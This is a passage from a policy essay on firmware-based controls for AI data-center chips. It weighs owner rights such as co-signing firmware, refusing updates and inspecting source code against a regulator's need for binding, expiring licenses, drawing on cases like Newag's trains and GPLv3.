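Two of the critics' other arguments, about lock-in and the red button, apply at least as strongly to AI chips as to PCs. Anderson noted that printer makers had used authentication chips since 1996 to reject other companies' ink cartridges. Nvidia sells networking equipment as well as GPUs, and a firmware check on which chips may work together could also favor its own cables and switches. A foreign government that worried about a red button for its PCs in 2003 has more reason to worry about one for a few data centers whose chips need regular permission to run.

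Large owners can defend themselves better than households can. A cloud company that buys 100,000 GPUs can negotiate a contract, hire experts and sue. But the Polish railways also had lawyers, and they still spent months without trains. Smaller cloud companies and universities would be in a similar position.

Full owner control and a binding rule can't coexist on one chip, but several weaker rights can coexist with a rule:

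| Owner's right | What the owner gives up | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| To co-sign firmware with the chipmaker | Running firmware of its own | Tightening a rule without the owner's consent |
| To refuse updates | Security fixes in the refused release | Prompt replacement of stolen keys and flawed rules |
| To inspect firmware but not change it | Repairing what it finds | Secrecy about how the check works |

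Requiring the owner to sign firmware alongside the chipmaker, as in Caliptra, prevents the chipmaker, or a government giving it orders, from secretly installing new firmware. But the two could still agree to remove a rule the firmware enforces, and a chipmaker may want to please its largest customers. Preventing this would require a regulator's signature too. The owner could still block stricter rules by refusing to sign, unless the old firmware expired. With expiry, the owner would have to sign or let its chips shut down, but the chipmaker would still have to show it every release first.

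**Refusing updates.** Owners can refuse updates without holding a key if the chip installs nothing until they agree. This protects a buyer from rules added after the sale, as the flexHEG ratchet would, and from a bad release. It also lets the buyer of a smuggled chip keep firmware that accepts a stolen key. An expiring license would close that loophole but would also remove most of the owner's right to refuse. Schoen made the same point about attestation, which was nominally voluntary while everyone faced pressure to accept it. A fixed testing period before an update becomes mandatory, such as 60 days, would preserve something useful for the owner but delay the regulator by the same amount of time.

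Owners could be allowed to inspect the firmware's source code, as Microsoft offered in 2003 when it promised to publish its trusted code. This option weakens the regulator's control least, because a sound signature check stays secure when everyone knows how it works, although publication does make flaws easier to find for owners who want to exploit them. Source code alone isn't enough, however. In the Newag case, the company said its source was clean, and the evidence against it came from the software installed on its trains. Owners would therefore need to check the firmware on the chip against the published source. They would also need legal protection for doing so, since Newag has sued the experts who examined its trains, alleging that they infringed its copyright by copying and decompiling its software.

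For data-center chips, inspection seems worth requiring in any scheme, and requiring the owner's signature on updates is worth the drawbacks where the buyer fears secret updates. Neither adequately replaces owner keys on a home computer, where the owner is the person at risk and has far less power to harm others than a data center's owner does.

The remaining question is which chips count as home computers. GPLv3 classifies a product by its normal use, regardless of who buys it, and resolves doubtful cases in the consumer's favor. The owner of a gaming card would have full control of it under that test, even if the card sat in a warehouse with 10,000 others, so a regulator would need another way to detect large clusters. Data-center GPUs raise the reverse problem, because older ones end up with hobbyists and small laboratories. If someone still had the key, the license signer could release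 these GPUs with a final license that never expires.
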